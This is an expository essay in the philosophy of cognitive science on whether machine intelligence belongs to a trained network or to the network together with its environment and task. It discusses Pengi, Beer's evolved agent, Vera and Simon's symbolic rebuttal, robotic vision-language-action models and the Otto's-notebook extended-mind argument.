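# Where machine intelligence is located: the network, or the network with its environment and task

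## The question of where machine intelligence is located

People who call a computer program intelligent usually mean that it does something well, such as recognising faces or winning at chess. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether the ability belongs to the trained program alone or to the program together with the equipment, surroundings and task it works with. The dispute began over human minds. From the 1980s on, a number of theorists argued that cognitive science had located too much of the mind inside the head, and most of the vocabulary for discussing machines comes from these theorists.

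Suppose a company trains an image classifier, a program that takes in a photograph and puts out a label such as "chair" or "fire extinguisher", for a robot that tidies offices. In the building where the engineers took their training photographs, the classifier labels 95% of objects correctly. In an older building across the street, with dim corridors and patterned carpets, the unchanged classifier labels 60% correctly. People could disagree about whether it is good at recognising objects. One person might say that it is, and that the second building is simply hard. Another might say that it was only ever good at recognising objects in the first building. A third might say that "good at recognising objects" describes the classifier and the first building taken together.

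Real classifiers fail like this. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) calls the problem brittleness and attributes it largely to shortcuts, which are statistical associations in the training data that yield correct answers for the wrong reasons. Perhaps every fire extinguisher in the first building hung on a white wall, and the classifier came to depend on the wall.

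Here, the *network* means the trained neural network by itself, a function from inputs to outputs whose internal numbers (its weights) stay fixed. The *system* is the network plus whatever is built around it, such as a camera, a memory, tools and the code that calls the network. The *environment* is what the system acts on and receives input from, such as an office building or a website. The *task* is what counts as success in that environment, including the scoring method. In the invented case, only the environment changed. If the company had also fitted a cheaper camera, the system would have changed too, and no one could tell from the two scores alone which change had hurt performance.

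### Four answers

The simplest answer is that intelligence is in the network. The best-known description of this view comes from a critic, Mitchell, who lists "Intelligence is all in the brain" as one of four fallacies in AI research. She traces it to the information-processing model of mid-twentieth-century psychology, which treats the mind as a kind of computer and the body as little more than its means of input and output. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of symbolic AI, made the same assumption when they hypothesized that a physical symbol system, something much like a digital computer, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Neural network researchers later abandoned the symbols but still assumed that intelligence was inside the system. Mitchell compares deep networks to a brain in a vat, passively taking in data and putting out instructions.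 She also finds the assumption in forecasts that treat human-level AI as a matter of matching the brain's hardware, such as Geoffrey Hinton's remark that people have trillions of connections while the biggest networks so far had only billions.

Mitchell's evidence against the assumption is mostly about humans. Brain areas for thinking have rich links to areas for sensing and moving, and everyday language relies on bodily metaphor. This doesn't settle whether an artificial intelligence must be put together the same way, and some researchers think it need not be. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They are referring to large language models. Erika Johnson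 reports for the University of California that they consider many qualities we associate with human cognition inessential to general intelligence.

The best argument for locating intelligence in the network is that copying its weights also copies its skill. If an engineer copies one file of weights onto phones in a thousand kitchens, most of the copies will distinguish a cup from a kettle, while an untrained network in the same kitchens will not distinguish any objects. The successes share the same weights, so it is natural to credit the weights. I think this is a good argument, but it is limited because the kitchens also share electric light, human-made objects and people who hold a phone the right way up. The argument attributes to the network whatever these shared conditions contribute.

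The *embedded* view accepts that last point but still places cognition inside the head. Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, describes it as the hypothesis that cognitive processes depend very heavily, and in previously unexpected ways, on outside props and the structure of the environment. His example is a person who wants to turn and speak to her best friend in a room where nothing else is moving. She could keep a detailed inner picture of the room and search it for a match to a stored image of his face, or she could glance around for signs of life. Glancing takes far less effort, and it works because the friend is the only other moving thing in the room. A psychologist who accepts the embedded view therefore studies how people exploit such facts about their surroundings, and expects to find less machinery in the head, but still holds that the person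 does the recognising. Rupert prefers this view on grounds of conservatism, since he would keep the more modest view unless a radical one explained something extra.

On the *extended* view, parts of the surroundings can be parts of the cognitive system. In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher David Barack and the AI researcher Andrew Jaegle apply a version of this view to intelligence, which they define as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. They hold that this disposition belongs to an agent-in-context, meaning the agent together with some of its environment, tools and culture. An agent, in their sense, needs only a policy, which is a rule that maps situations and rewards onto actions, and the apparatus that carries the policy out, so a network running on a computer can qualify. They would say of the tidying robot that the classifier-in-the-first-building is good at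 recognising objects and that the classifier alone is neither good nor bad at it. Their argument starts from the example of a man who uses a notebook to find his way.

On the *enactive* view, cognition is an activity, something an agent does in engaging with its world. In most versions the agent must be a living one that maintains itself and to which things therefore matter. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, credit the approach to Francisco Varela and colleagues, who set it out in *The Embodied Mind* in 1991. Enactivists often use perception as an example. As a person walks round a table, its look changes in step with their movements, and enactivists hold that seeing the table consists partly in mastery of such patterns. Newen and Gallagher cite a device for blind people that turns the signals of a head-mounted camera into touches on the skin or tongue. After some hours of practice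 a user could make out the shapes of a table and the chairs around it, but only if the user controlled the camera's movements. An enactivist would probably deny that a classifier perceives anything when someone else gives it photographs one at a time, however accurately it classifies them. The device does not prove this, since a defender of the embedded view can reply that moving the camera yields better data for a process that stays in the head.

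Writers often use *situated view* for any of the last three answers. These share the idea that intelligent behaviour should be explained by looking at the agent's interactions with its surroundings, but they have little else in common.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between three claims, which it helps to name.

*Causal dependence* is the claim that a system's performance depends causally on its surroundings. For the tidying robot, one can test this by keeping the network fixed, changing the building and comparing the scores, and the claim easily holds. Hardly anyone denies causal dependence, and someone who locates intelligence in the network can fully accept it, although the size of the effect in a given case is often surprising.

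*Ownership* is the claim that the disposition to perform belongs to the larger whole and not to the network. A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions, as fragile glass breaks when struck. The fragility belongs entirely to the glass, even though something else must strike it. So a disposition can belong to one thing and still depend on conditions outside that thing to be displayed. Barack and Jaegle raise this difficulty against their own view. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and cannot do so without carbon dioxide, but nobody concludes that the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant. They call the problem profound and add a condition to deal with it, which is that anything the agent needs for every type of task, as a person needs oxygen, stays outside the system. Whether or not that condition works, it is a further argument that a fall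 from 95 to 60 does not supply.

*Constitution* is the claim that the surroundings are literally part of the cognition, not just a causal influence on it. Newen and Gallagher illustrate the difference with a car. Fuel is causally relevant to driving, but a car with an empty tank is still a car, whereas having a motor is part of what makes it one. Embedded views treat the surroundings as causally relevant, like the fuel, while extended and enactive views often treat some of them as constitutive, like the motor, as Gallagher (2023) points out in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*. Rupert warns against inferring that one thing is part of another because we cannot understand the second without the first. A historian cannot fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Fred Adams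 and Kenneth Aizawa make a related objection, that defenders of the extended mind find a causal link between a person and a notebook and then count the notebook as part of the person's thinking. Andy Clark, one of the two philosophers who proposed the extended mind, replies that nothing is cognitive by its own nature, not even a neuron. A thing counts as cognitive because of its role in the whole, so the notebook cannot be ruled out just because it is paper.

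Aizawa also gave a positive argument that cognition is internal, at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in 2022. Certain drugs block the signals from nerves to muscles and leave a patient temporarily paralysed, but awake and thinking. If thought continues without significant movement or interaction with the environment, such interaction looks like a cause of thought rather than thought itself. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, record the philosopher Lisa Miracchi's reply that the outside world may still help constitute the patient's thoughts, for instance by determining what they are about. The drug case seems to me to count against the idea that all cognition is moment-to-moment interaction, but much less against the idea that some of it is.

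A system can also own an ability without all of its parts constituting the cognition behind it. A relay team can run 400 metres faster than any of its members could alone, so the ability belongs to the team, but each runner still breathes with her own lungs. Similarly, a network and a building might jointly own the disposition to label objects correctly, even if all the processing that counts as cognition happens in the network. Evidence of causal dependence is therefore not in itself evidence of ownership, and establishing ownership does not establish constitution.

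### Why "which is better?" may have no answer

Causal dependence has milder and stronger forms, which a small table of made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose that engineers test two networks on the same labelling task, indoors and outdoors, and record the percentage of correct labels.

| | Indoors | Outdoors | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Network B | 60 | 80 | 70 |

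A *main effect* is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the others. The main effect of the choice of network is zero here, because both networks average 70. The main effect of the environment is 10 points, since the two networks together average 75 indoors and 65 outdoors. Neither main effect shows that the better network depends on the environment. The *interaction effect* is the extent to which the difference one factor makes depends on the level of another. A leads by 30 points indoors and trails by 30 outdoors, so the interaction contrast, A's indoor lead minus its outdoor lead, is 30 − (−30) = 60 points.

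Compare a case in which A leads by 20 in both places.

| | Indoors | Outdoors | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Network B | 70 | 50 | 60 |

The environment matters more on average than before, since both networks lose 20 points when used outside. But the interaction contrast is 20 − 20 = 0, and A is better wherever it is used, so we can call it the better network without specifying an environment.

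In the first table, whether A or B is better depends on the environment. Averaging the indoor and outdoor scores equally still means choosing an environment, one that is half indoors and half outdoors. If a robot spends a share *p* of its time indoors, A scores 50 + 40*p* on average and B scores 80 − 20*p*, so the two are equal at *p* = 0.5. At 70% indoors, A scores 78 and B scores 66. At 30%, A scores 62 and B scores 74. In the second table, A scores higher at every value of *p*.

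An interaction does not always reverse the order, though. If A scored 90 and 60 where B scored 70 and 55, A's lead would shrink from 20 points to 5, an interaction contrast of 15, but A would still be the better choice in both cases. The question has no general answer only if the lead changes sign.

In a similar example from Barack and Jaegle, one agent scores 1.0 on a first test and 0 on a second, while another scores 0.5 on both. Anyone who weights the tests equally must call the two agents equally intelligent. Barack and Jaegle accept such comparisons once someone has chosen a weighting, but deny that any single ranking covers all agents, contexts and tasks. They treat "A is intelligent" as shorthand for "A-in-X is intelligent", where X is a context that suits A.

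The first table does not prove whether skill belongs to the network alone or to the network with its environment. Someone who locates skill in the network can say that A has two dispositions, to score 90 indoors and 50 outdoors, and that it has both in either setting. "A would score 90 indoors" is true of A even when it is outdoors. But a crossing interaction does rule out a single quantity of skill in each network that determines which will do better everywhere.

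### Belief

The same question arises about belief, a state of taking something to be the case, which can be true or false and which guides action. We explain why a woman picked up her umbrella by saying that she believed it would rain. When a chatbot gives the boiling point of water, it is less clear whether anything has a belief, and if so, whether it belongs to the network, the system around it or the character the chatbot presents to its user. Clark and David Chalmers, in a passage that Rupert quotes, support the larger whole, arguing that features of the environment can partly make up a person's beliefs when those features play the right sort of role in driving cognitive processes. Philosophers also disagree about what a belief is, so a verdict about the chatbot depends on the theory of belief as well as on where one draws the boundary.

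## Pengi and Beer's evolved agent: skill that relies on the surroundings

It is easier to see what the surroundings contribute in small systems than in chatbots, because a person can trace every step a small system takes. The usual starting example is an ant, described in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) by Herbert Simon, whose hypothesis about symbol systems put intelligence inside the machine. The ant walks home across a beach, and its track is irregular and hard to describe, with detours round pebbles and zigzags up small dunes. To make that track, the ant may need only a rough sense of where home lies and a habit of turning aside when something blocks its way. Most of the irregularity comes from the beach, but someone who saw only the track might credit the ant with an elaborate route plan.

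Simon thought the same was true of people. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) quotes his conclusion that "most of the complexity" of a person's behavior "may be drawn from his environment".

The ant shows that complicated behaviour need not come from complicated machinery. But the ant would get home more easily without the pebbles that make its path crooked. In the two cases that follow, the surroundings both shape the agent's behaviour and help it succeed.

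### Pengi

In the 1980s, most AI programs that acted did so by planning. They built a symbolic description of the situation, searched it for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, and carried out the sequence. In *Pengi* (1987), Philip Agre and David Chapman of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described a program that played the video game Pengo, engaging in complex and apparently planned activity without explicit models of the world.

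In Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees hunt it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube into the bee. The bees drift towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds. A plan to sneak behind a particular cube and kick it at a particular bee usually fails because the bee flies off or another bee kicks the cube away.

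Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, explains how the program copes. Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system performs a fixed set of operations on the picture of the board, such as finding a moving object near a given point or checking whether the space between two objects is clear. It also has a few markers for tracking objects. Once a marker is on a bee, it follows the bee around. The central system consists of several hundred logic gates with no memory of their own. On each clock tick, the gates take in the latest visual results and put out a joystick movement and new requests to the visual system.

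Pengi uses what Agre calls *deictic* representations, such as "the-bee-I-am-attacking", which pick things out by their relation to the player and their role in what the player is doing. They are indexical, like the words "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. A conventional program would instead have kept a list of everything on the board, with names like BEE-34 and ICE-CUBE-61, and updated it as things moved. In Pengi, the same gates deal with whichever bee is under attack, whether it is BEE-34 or BEE-35.

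This saves a lot of machinery, but the agent can fail to notice that one object is playing two roles. Agre gives an example from his own life. He was reading a newspaper at an outdoor café when a breeze got up, so he put his coffee mug on the paper to hold it down. A little later he picked up the mug to take a sip, and the newspaper started to blow away. He had not connected the-cup-I-am-drinking-from with the paperweight.

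In one attack that Agre works through in detail, the penguin, an ice cube and a bee are near one another, and the cube is already in line with the bee.

1. Marker 0 goes onto the penguin on the first tick of the game and stays there.
2. Marker 2 jumps between moving objects near the penguin. When it lands on a bee that is closer than the one under marker 1, marker 1 moves to the closer bee, which becomes the current target.
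3. Marker 3 tries nearby ice cubes. A cube will do as a projectile if it is standing still, if nothing lies between it and the bee, and if the bee is not about to get to it first.
4. The gates compare the directions between the bee, the cube and the penguin. The penguin is too low to kick the cube at the bee, so the output is "up" until penguin and cube are level.
5. The output is then "right" until the penguin touches the cube.
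6. The output is "kick", and the cube slides towards the bee.

Pengi takes each of these steps because the board at that moment meets the conditions for it, and it keeps checking the conditions for all the steps. It does not store the list. If the bee leaves the line of fire during step 5, the attack stops. If a closer bee turns up, marker 1 moves to that bee and a different attack may begin.

Pengi can perform a two-kick trick without a plan, though the trick appears to require one. When no cube is in line with a bee, the penguin kicks one cube so that it stops against another, in line with the bee, then walks round and kicks the first cube again. Pengi makes the second kick because a cube is in line with a bee, rather than because the kick is the next step in a plan, and it would do the same if the cube had got there some other way.

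The board therefore does what memory does in a planning program. If someone blanked the screen after the first kick, a planner could still work out its next move from its stored description, but Pengi's gates would lack the information they need to choose one. Pengi's causal dependence on the board is strong, because the program was designed on the assumption that the relevant facts would be in view whenever it needed them.

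It is less clear how much of Pengi's skill to credit to the board. Agre reports that Pengi plays a little better than he does and wins from time to time. But he and Chapman wrote its visual routines by hand after studying the game, so they built a good deal of knowledge about bees and ice cubes into the wiring. This fits Agre's thesis that a designer who understands how an agent and its world interact can build a simpler agent.

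People also asked Agre whether the picture of the board was itself a world model. He replied that an image records only the intensity of light at each point, not what the objects are or how they relate, and that it changes with the viewer's position. The second point is weak for Pengi, as Agre partly concedes, because Pengi never changes position and always sees the whole board. A robot in an office building, by contrast, cannot see most of its world at any one time.

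### Sonja and Brooks's robots

Chapman later wrote a program called Sonja, which he describes in *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990). Sonja plays a different video game, in which a woman warrior explores a dungeon. Chapman based its visual system on evidence about human vision, including how people search a scene. Sonja can also use advice from a human while it plays.

In Chapman's example, the adviser says "Go in and get the amulet". The screen shows three amulets, one beside the warrior and two inside a room. Sonja has to search the scene for an amulet that fits the instruction, which rules out the nearest one because it is not in the room. A ghost blocks the way to the door, so Sonja kills it, although nobody told it to. As Sonja starts shooting at a demon, the adviser says "Use a knife". In this game a knife can open a locked door or kill a monster. There are no doors to open, so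 Sonja throws the knife at the demon.

The program Sonja uses the scene and what it is already doing to work out what a short instruction leaves open, such as which amulet to fetch or what to do with the knife. The adviser therefore does not have to spell out every step, provided both can see the same dungeon.

Chapman's supervisor, Rodney Brooks, was meanwhile building physical robots at MIT on similar principles. He gave a robot several layers of simple behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering about. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and higher layers could override lower ones. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. A robot that looks often enough does not need to keep an internal copy of its surroundings. This works well for things the robot can currently sense, such as a chair leg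 in front of it, but the robot would need something more to find a charging station on another floor.

### Did these programs use symbols after all?

Simon was not persuaded that this work required a new kind of theory. In 1993, he and Alonso Vera argued that the programs people cited as examples of situated action were symbolic systems like any others. They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something. A pattern designates a thing if the system can use the pattern to access the thing, and so act on it or be affected by it. By this definition, symbols need not be words, and a system can use them without planning.

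Pengi would qualify because the signal on its wire for "the cube is in line with the bee" depends on a particular cube and a particular bee, and leads Pengi to kick that cube at that bee.

Vera and Simon's best evidence is a pair of programs for the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

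The first program breaks the problem into smaller ones. To move three disks to the right-hand peg, it sets three goals in order: move the top two to the middle peg, move the largest to the right, and move the two from the middle onto the largest. It breaks up the two-disk problems in the same way and keeps a list of unfinished goals, so it never has to look at the pegs.

The second program checks the pegs before every move and keeps no such list. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the right-hand peg and moves it there if it can. If it can't, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg. At the start, the large disk has to go right, but the medium disk is on top of it. The medium disk has to go to the middle, but the small disk is on top of that. The small disk can move, so it goes right, and the program checks the pegs again.

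Vera and Simon point out that the second program meets every requirement of the situated view and is plainly symbolic. They are right, so whether a program uses symbols is a separate question from where its skill is located. Both programs use symbols, but only the second relies on the pegs as it works. If someone hides the pegs, the first program can still list all the correct moves, but the second cannot start. If someone moves a disk halfway through, the second program continues from the new arrangement, while the first is "in deep and incurable trouble", as Vera and Simon put it. Which program is better depends on whether hidden pegs or moved disks are more likely.

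Advocates of the situated view objected to the breadth of the definition. Agre had already faced a similar challenge in 1988, when people asked whether Pengi's markers were simply variables. He answered that they could be called variables, but only by using the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness". A variable connects a name to its current value, both inside the machine, whereas a marker connects the machine to a bee. He also warned that hyphenated phrases like "the-bee-I-am-attacking" are labels for theorists' convenience and do not occur inside Pengi.

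In *Response to Vera and Simon*, Clancey made the related complaint that they conflated structures in the nervous system with the representations that people make, look at and rearrange, such as words on a page. Showing that these are the same kind of thing would take evidence, which a definition covering both does not provide.

By then the two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Vera and Simon say that if the situated view means only that behaviour involves more than internal planning, "the symbolic approach has never disagreed". They also describe Phoenix, a system that fights simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers have reflexes that pull them back from the flames within seconds, and separate planning components schedule work over hours. Its designers doubted that reflexes alone could get several bulldozers to meet at one place on the far side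 of a fire.

### Beer's falling circles and diamonds

Pengi's designers could say what every gate was for. In 2003 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed an agent whose network had evolved rather than being designed by hand. In the simulation, objects fell from above while the agent slid left and right. It had to catch circles, by ending up underneath them, and avoid diamonds.

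The agent has a round body 30 units across. The circles are the same size, while the diamonds have sides of 30 units and are therefore about 42 units wide. The agent's eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray gives a stronger signal the nearer an object is along it. The agent's network has 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, feed five interneurons, which are connected to one another and drive two motor neurons.

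Each neuron obeys the same equation:

τᵢ · dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here *sᵢ* is the state of neuron *i*, a number that changes over time. When there is no input, the term −*sᵢ* makes the state decay towards zero. The sum adds up the signals from other neurons, each multiplied by a connection strength *wⱼᵢ*. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes each signal into the range from 0 to 1. The gain *gⱼ* sets how sharply neuron *j* responds, and the bias *θⱼ* sets how readily it responds. *Iᵢ* is input from outside, which only the sensory neurons receive. The larger the time constant *τᵢ*, the more slowly the neuron reacts to a change in its input.

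The network is only half of the model. In a paper of 1995, *A dynamical systems perspective on agent–environment interaction*, Beer had written the general case as a pair of equations, which in simplified form are:

da/dt = A(a, S(e))

de/dt = E(e, M(a))

The agent's state is *a* and the environment's state is *e*. In the first equation, the change in *a* depends on *a* and on what the agent's senses, *S*, pick up from the environment. In the second, the change in *e* depends on *e* and on what the agent's movements, *M*, do to the environment. Each equation contains the other's variable, so neither can be solved alone.

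In the falling-object model, *a* is the list of 14 neuron states and *e* is the position of the object relative to the agent, *x* units to the side and *y* units above. The second equation then becomes two short ones:

dx/dt = 5[σ(s₁₃ + θ₁₃) − σ(s₁₄ + θ₁₄)]

dy/dt = −3

The object falls at a steady 3 units per unit of time. Its sideways position relative to the agent, *x*, changes at 5 times the difference between the two motor neurons' outputs. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, *x* changes at 5 × 0.6 = 3 units per unit of time, as fast as the object falls. If they are equal, the agent stays where it is. The new *x* changes what the rays pick up, which changes the neurons, which changes *x* again. The whole model has 16 equations, 14 for the neurons and two for the object's position.

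Beer set the connection strengths and other parameters by artificial evolution, in which a program randomly varies a population of networks and keeps the better ones. A network scored well if it ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. Seven of the 14 runs produced an average score above 90%, and Beer analysed the best agent overall. It scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used during evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. These percentages are averages of a score based on distance, not the share of objects the agent sorted correctly.

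The remaining errors have recognisable causes. The agent tends to miss circles from two bands of starting positions that lie between those used during evolution. It also catches any diamond that starts exactly above its centre. The left and right halves of the network are mirror images, so in that position nothing can push the agent to either side.

### When and where the agent tells them apart

The agent first moves to bring any object into the middle of its view, then scans back and forth beneath the object. If the object is a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent comes to rest, but if it is a diamond, the agent makes a large move away.

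Beer turned circles into diamonds at different moments during the fall to find out when the agent had "decided". As he made the switch later, the result changed back and forth several times between avoiding and catching, whereas a single moment of decision would have produced only one change, from avoiding to catching. The agent was largely committed to a catch each time it reversed direction and uncommitted during the later scans between reversals. Beer concludes that one can't speak of a stable decision until the agent has almost finished carrying it out.

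Beer also held objects at fixed heights instead of letting them fall. When the object was 75 units above it, the agent correctly moved under a circle and away from a diamond. At 50 units it did the opposite. Evolution had not selected against this because, in a normal trial, the agent has already moved under or away from the object by the time it gets that close. The network is the same at both heights, but anyone who interpreted its movements as answers to "is this a circle?" would have to take moving under the object as "yes" at 75 units and "no" at 50.

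Beer explains the behaviour by working out, for each position of the object, the sideways speed the agent would settle on if the object stayed there. At some positions the agent would move towards the object, at others it would move away, and in a central region it would stop. But the neurons respond slowly and the object keeps falling, so the agent never quite settles. Instead it overshoots, which produces the scans. A circle eventually drifts into the central region slowly enough to get stuck there, and the agent catches it. A diamond is wider and touches more of the rays from further up, so the positions that make the agent move away begin higher and take effect before the diamond can get stuck. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

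The agent's behavior only partly fits the simpler explanation that the network measures width. The agent mostly catches objects less than about 33 units wide and mostly avoids wider ones, but it also catches many that are about 40 units wide. Beer traced these mistakes to timing. As objects get wider, the central region moves up, and the agent's path can run into it on an earlier scan. Two still earlier crossings remained, so he predicted two more ranges of mistaken catches, for diamonds wider than any the agent had met. He found one between about 48 and 54 units and another starting at about 59. These ranges would be hard to predict from the idea of a width detector with a cut-off at 33.

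Beer found no neuron or group of neurons that stood for a circle, a corner or a width. Removing one of the interneurons lowered the score on circles from 95.08% to 88.77% and hardly affected diamonds. When he instead cut one connection between two interneurons only at the moment a circle entered the central region, the agent went on to avoid circles. That connection is crucial at that moment, but neither neuron is a circle detector, since the interneurons are active at several points in trials with both shapes.

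Beer goes further, saying that in a real sense the network does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, because the distinction arises only when the network has its particular body and environment. The tests with objects held still support this, because they show that the network's response sorts the shapes correctly only in combination with the fall. They are better evidence than the absence of a circle neuron, which would not be enough because many networks spread information over all their parts.

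Even so, someone who locates the skill in the network can reply that the network, like the fragile glass, has a disposition of its own, which is to catch circles that fall at 3 units per unit of time. Beer says that the agent's behaviour is a property only of the whole coupled system. This is true almost by definition of the path that the agent takes under an object, since the path consists of values of *x* and *y*. It doesn't follow that the ability to produce such paths belongs to the whole system. Beer does establish that nobody can explain the ability by describing the network alone, because the explanation must combine the sluggishness of the neurons with the speed of the fall and the width of the object.

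### Things that are absent or abstract

Pengi and Beer's agent have the advantage that what they deal with is in front of them. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without Representing?* (1995), argued that critics of internal representation had chosen such convenient examples. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, as when a person plans next summer's holiday. Others involve abstract properties whose instances have little in common physically. A burglar looking for valuables has to group a stamp, a necklace and a painting together, although no simple sensory signal marks all three.

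Pengi does slightly better on this test than one might expect, because it can respond to something that has not happened yet. After the penguin kicks a cube, the visual system can trace the cube's path across the board and put a marker on whatever it will hit. But it does this by looking along a visible row of the board. Agre acknowledges that other activities would require a central system with memory, and the ability to visualise things that are not in view. He thought that a harder version of the game might even require a plan, perhaps in something like natural language.

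Beer grants that the criticism is partly right, because the object is always in the agent's field of view. But he replies that the same view can lead to different movements depending on the state of the agent's neurons, which reflects what happened earlier. He thinks an agent needs internal state to go beyond its immediate surroundings, but that internal state is not the same as representation, since nearly every physical system has internal state.

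This reply works for the circles and diamonds, but it would be harder to defend if the object disappeared halfway down and the agent still had to end up underneath it. The network would then need an internal state that varied with where the object had been and guided the agent to the right place. Many philosophers would call such a state a representation of the object's position. Beer could still reject that term, but a state inside the agent would be doing what the visible object did before. He and his colleagues had begun work on tasks involving short-term memory for this reason.

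Clark's commentary on Beer, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, raises a different difficulty. A child playing the circles and diamonds task as a video game may move the wrong way and know at once that she has made a mistake. People read a sign that says "Do Not Flush", understand it, and flush anyway. In both cases, what the person does doesn't match what she judges. Beer's agent has no judgement apart from its movements, so it cannot make this sort of mistake. Clark suspects that if a system really knew the difference between circles and diamonds, researchers would find inner states that code for it. He admits that asking for this may seem like moving the goalposts.

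The objection limits what the two cases can support, but it doesn't show that Beer's method fails, since one can also write equations for an agent with memory. Pengi and Beer's agent need so little inside them because they can consult the board and the falling object at every moment. When a task removes those things, the agent has to rely more on internal processing or on some record that it keeps.

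### Robots with large trained networks

Many of the robots that laboratories and companies built in 2025 and 2026 run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The company Physical Intelligence presented one such model, π0.5, in 2025 and tested it on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, then produces about a second of motor commands and takes in new camera images.

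Some of this resembles Agre's and Brooks's work. The robot keeps looking at the room and choosing its next movement from what it sees, without a hand-built list of every object and its position. If someone moves the plate, the next image shows it in its new place. The robot also has to work out from the scene which plate an instruction refers to, as Sonja did with the amulets. Some newer systems also choose where to look.

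Other parts of the approach have been dropped. The written subtask is a small piece of planning, and during a burst of motor commands the robot follows a sequence it chose beforehand. Helix, a system the company Figure announced in 2025, uses a large network to interpret the scene and the instruction several times a second, and a smaller one to issue movement commands 200 times a second. This design is closer to Phoenix, with its planning components and reflexes, than to Pengi.

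The engineers also no longer build small machinery fitted to a single environment. Agre and Chapman studied one game and wired what they learned into a few hundred gates. A vision-language-action model has billions of weights, and its makers train it on many different rooms so that it will work in rooms they have never studied. More of the information the robot needs about kitchens is therefore in the network, although the robot still depends on a new kitchen being reasonably like the ones used in training. It is also much harder to find out how the robot and the room together produce the behaviour. Beer could follow his agent's behaviour through 16 equations and predict errors nobody had yet seen, but with a network of this size engineers mostly have to change the kitchen and see what happens.

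## Otto's notebook and the argument that intelligence extends beyond the agent

Pengi does not need to remember the board because it can always see it. People often have to act on facts they cannot see, such as the address of a museum across town, and many write such facts down. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that a written record can be part of a person's mind. Barack and Jaegle later adapted their example to argue that intelligence belongs to agents together with their surroundings.

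### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes new information in it and looks up old information. When he hears about the exhibition, he opens the notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there.

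Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she stopped to remember it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto likewise believed it before he opened his notebook. They hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and the line in Otto's notebook guides his walk just as the stored memory guides Inga's. They find it needlessly complicated to say instead that Otto believes only that his notebook contains the address. Otto uses the notebook all day, so every explanation of what he does would need an extra step about the notebook, and nobody explains Inga's actions by citing her beliefs about her memory.

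"The Extended Mind" adds a Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum's address was on 51st Street, so he walks there. If the twins go to different streets because they believe different things, the difference in belief must lie outside their heads, because their heads are alike.

Both examples rest on what philosophers now call the *parity principle*, the idea that if something outside the head does a job we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head, it is part of the cognitive process. Clark and Chalmers introduce the principle with the video game Tetris, in which the player turns falling shapes so that they fit into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and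 players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does, most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook that support counting it as part of his mind, so not every handy object would qualify. When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can get at the information easily, he automatically trusts what he reads, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

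### Part of the mind, or an aid to it?

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa use the term *coupling-constitution fallacy* for the inference that a notebook is part of someone's mind because the person and the notebook interact closely, or are coupled. One thing can affect another without being part of it, as when nerve cells release a chemical that makes a muscle contract, but the release is not part of the contraction.

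The charge is fair against anyone who argues from close interaction alone. Clark and Chalmers sometimes write as if coupling were enough, but their case for Otto relies on the notebook doing what Inga's memory does. No one would call what a pencil does thinking, even if it happened in the head. If the pencil were part of the mathematician's calculating, it still would not be thinking about sums, any more than one of her neurons is.

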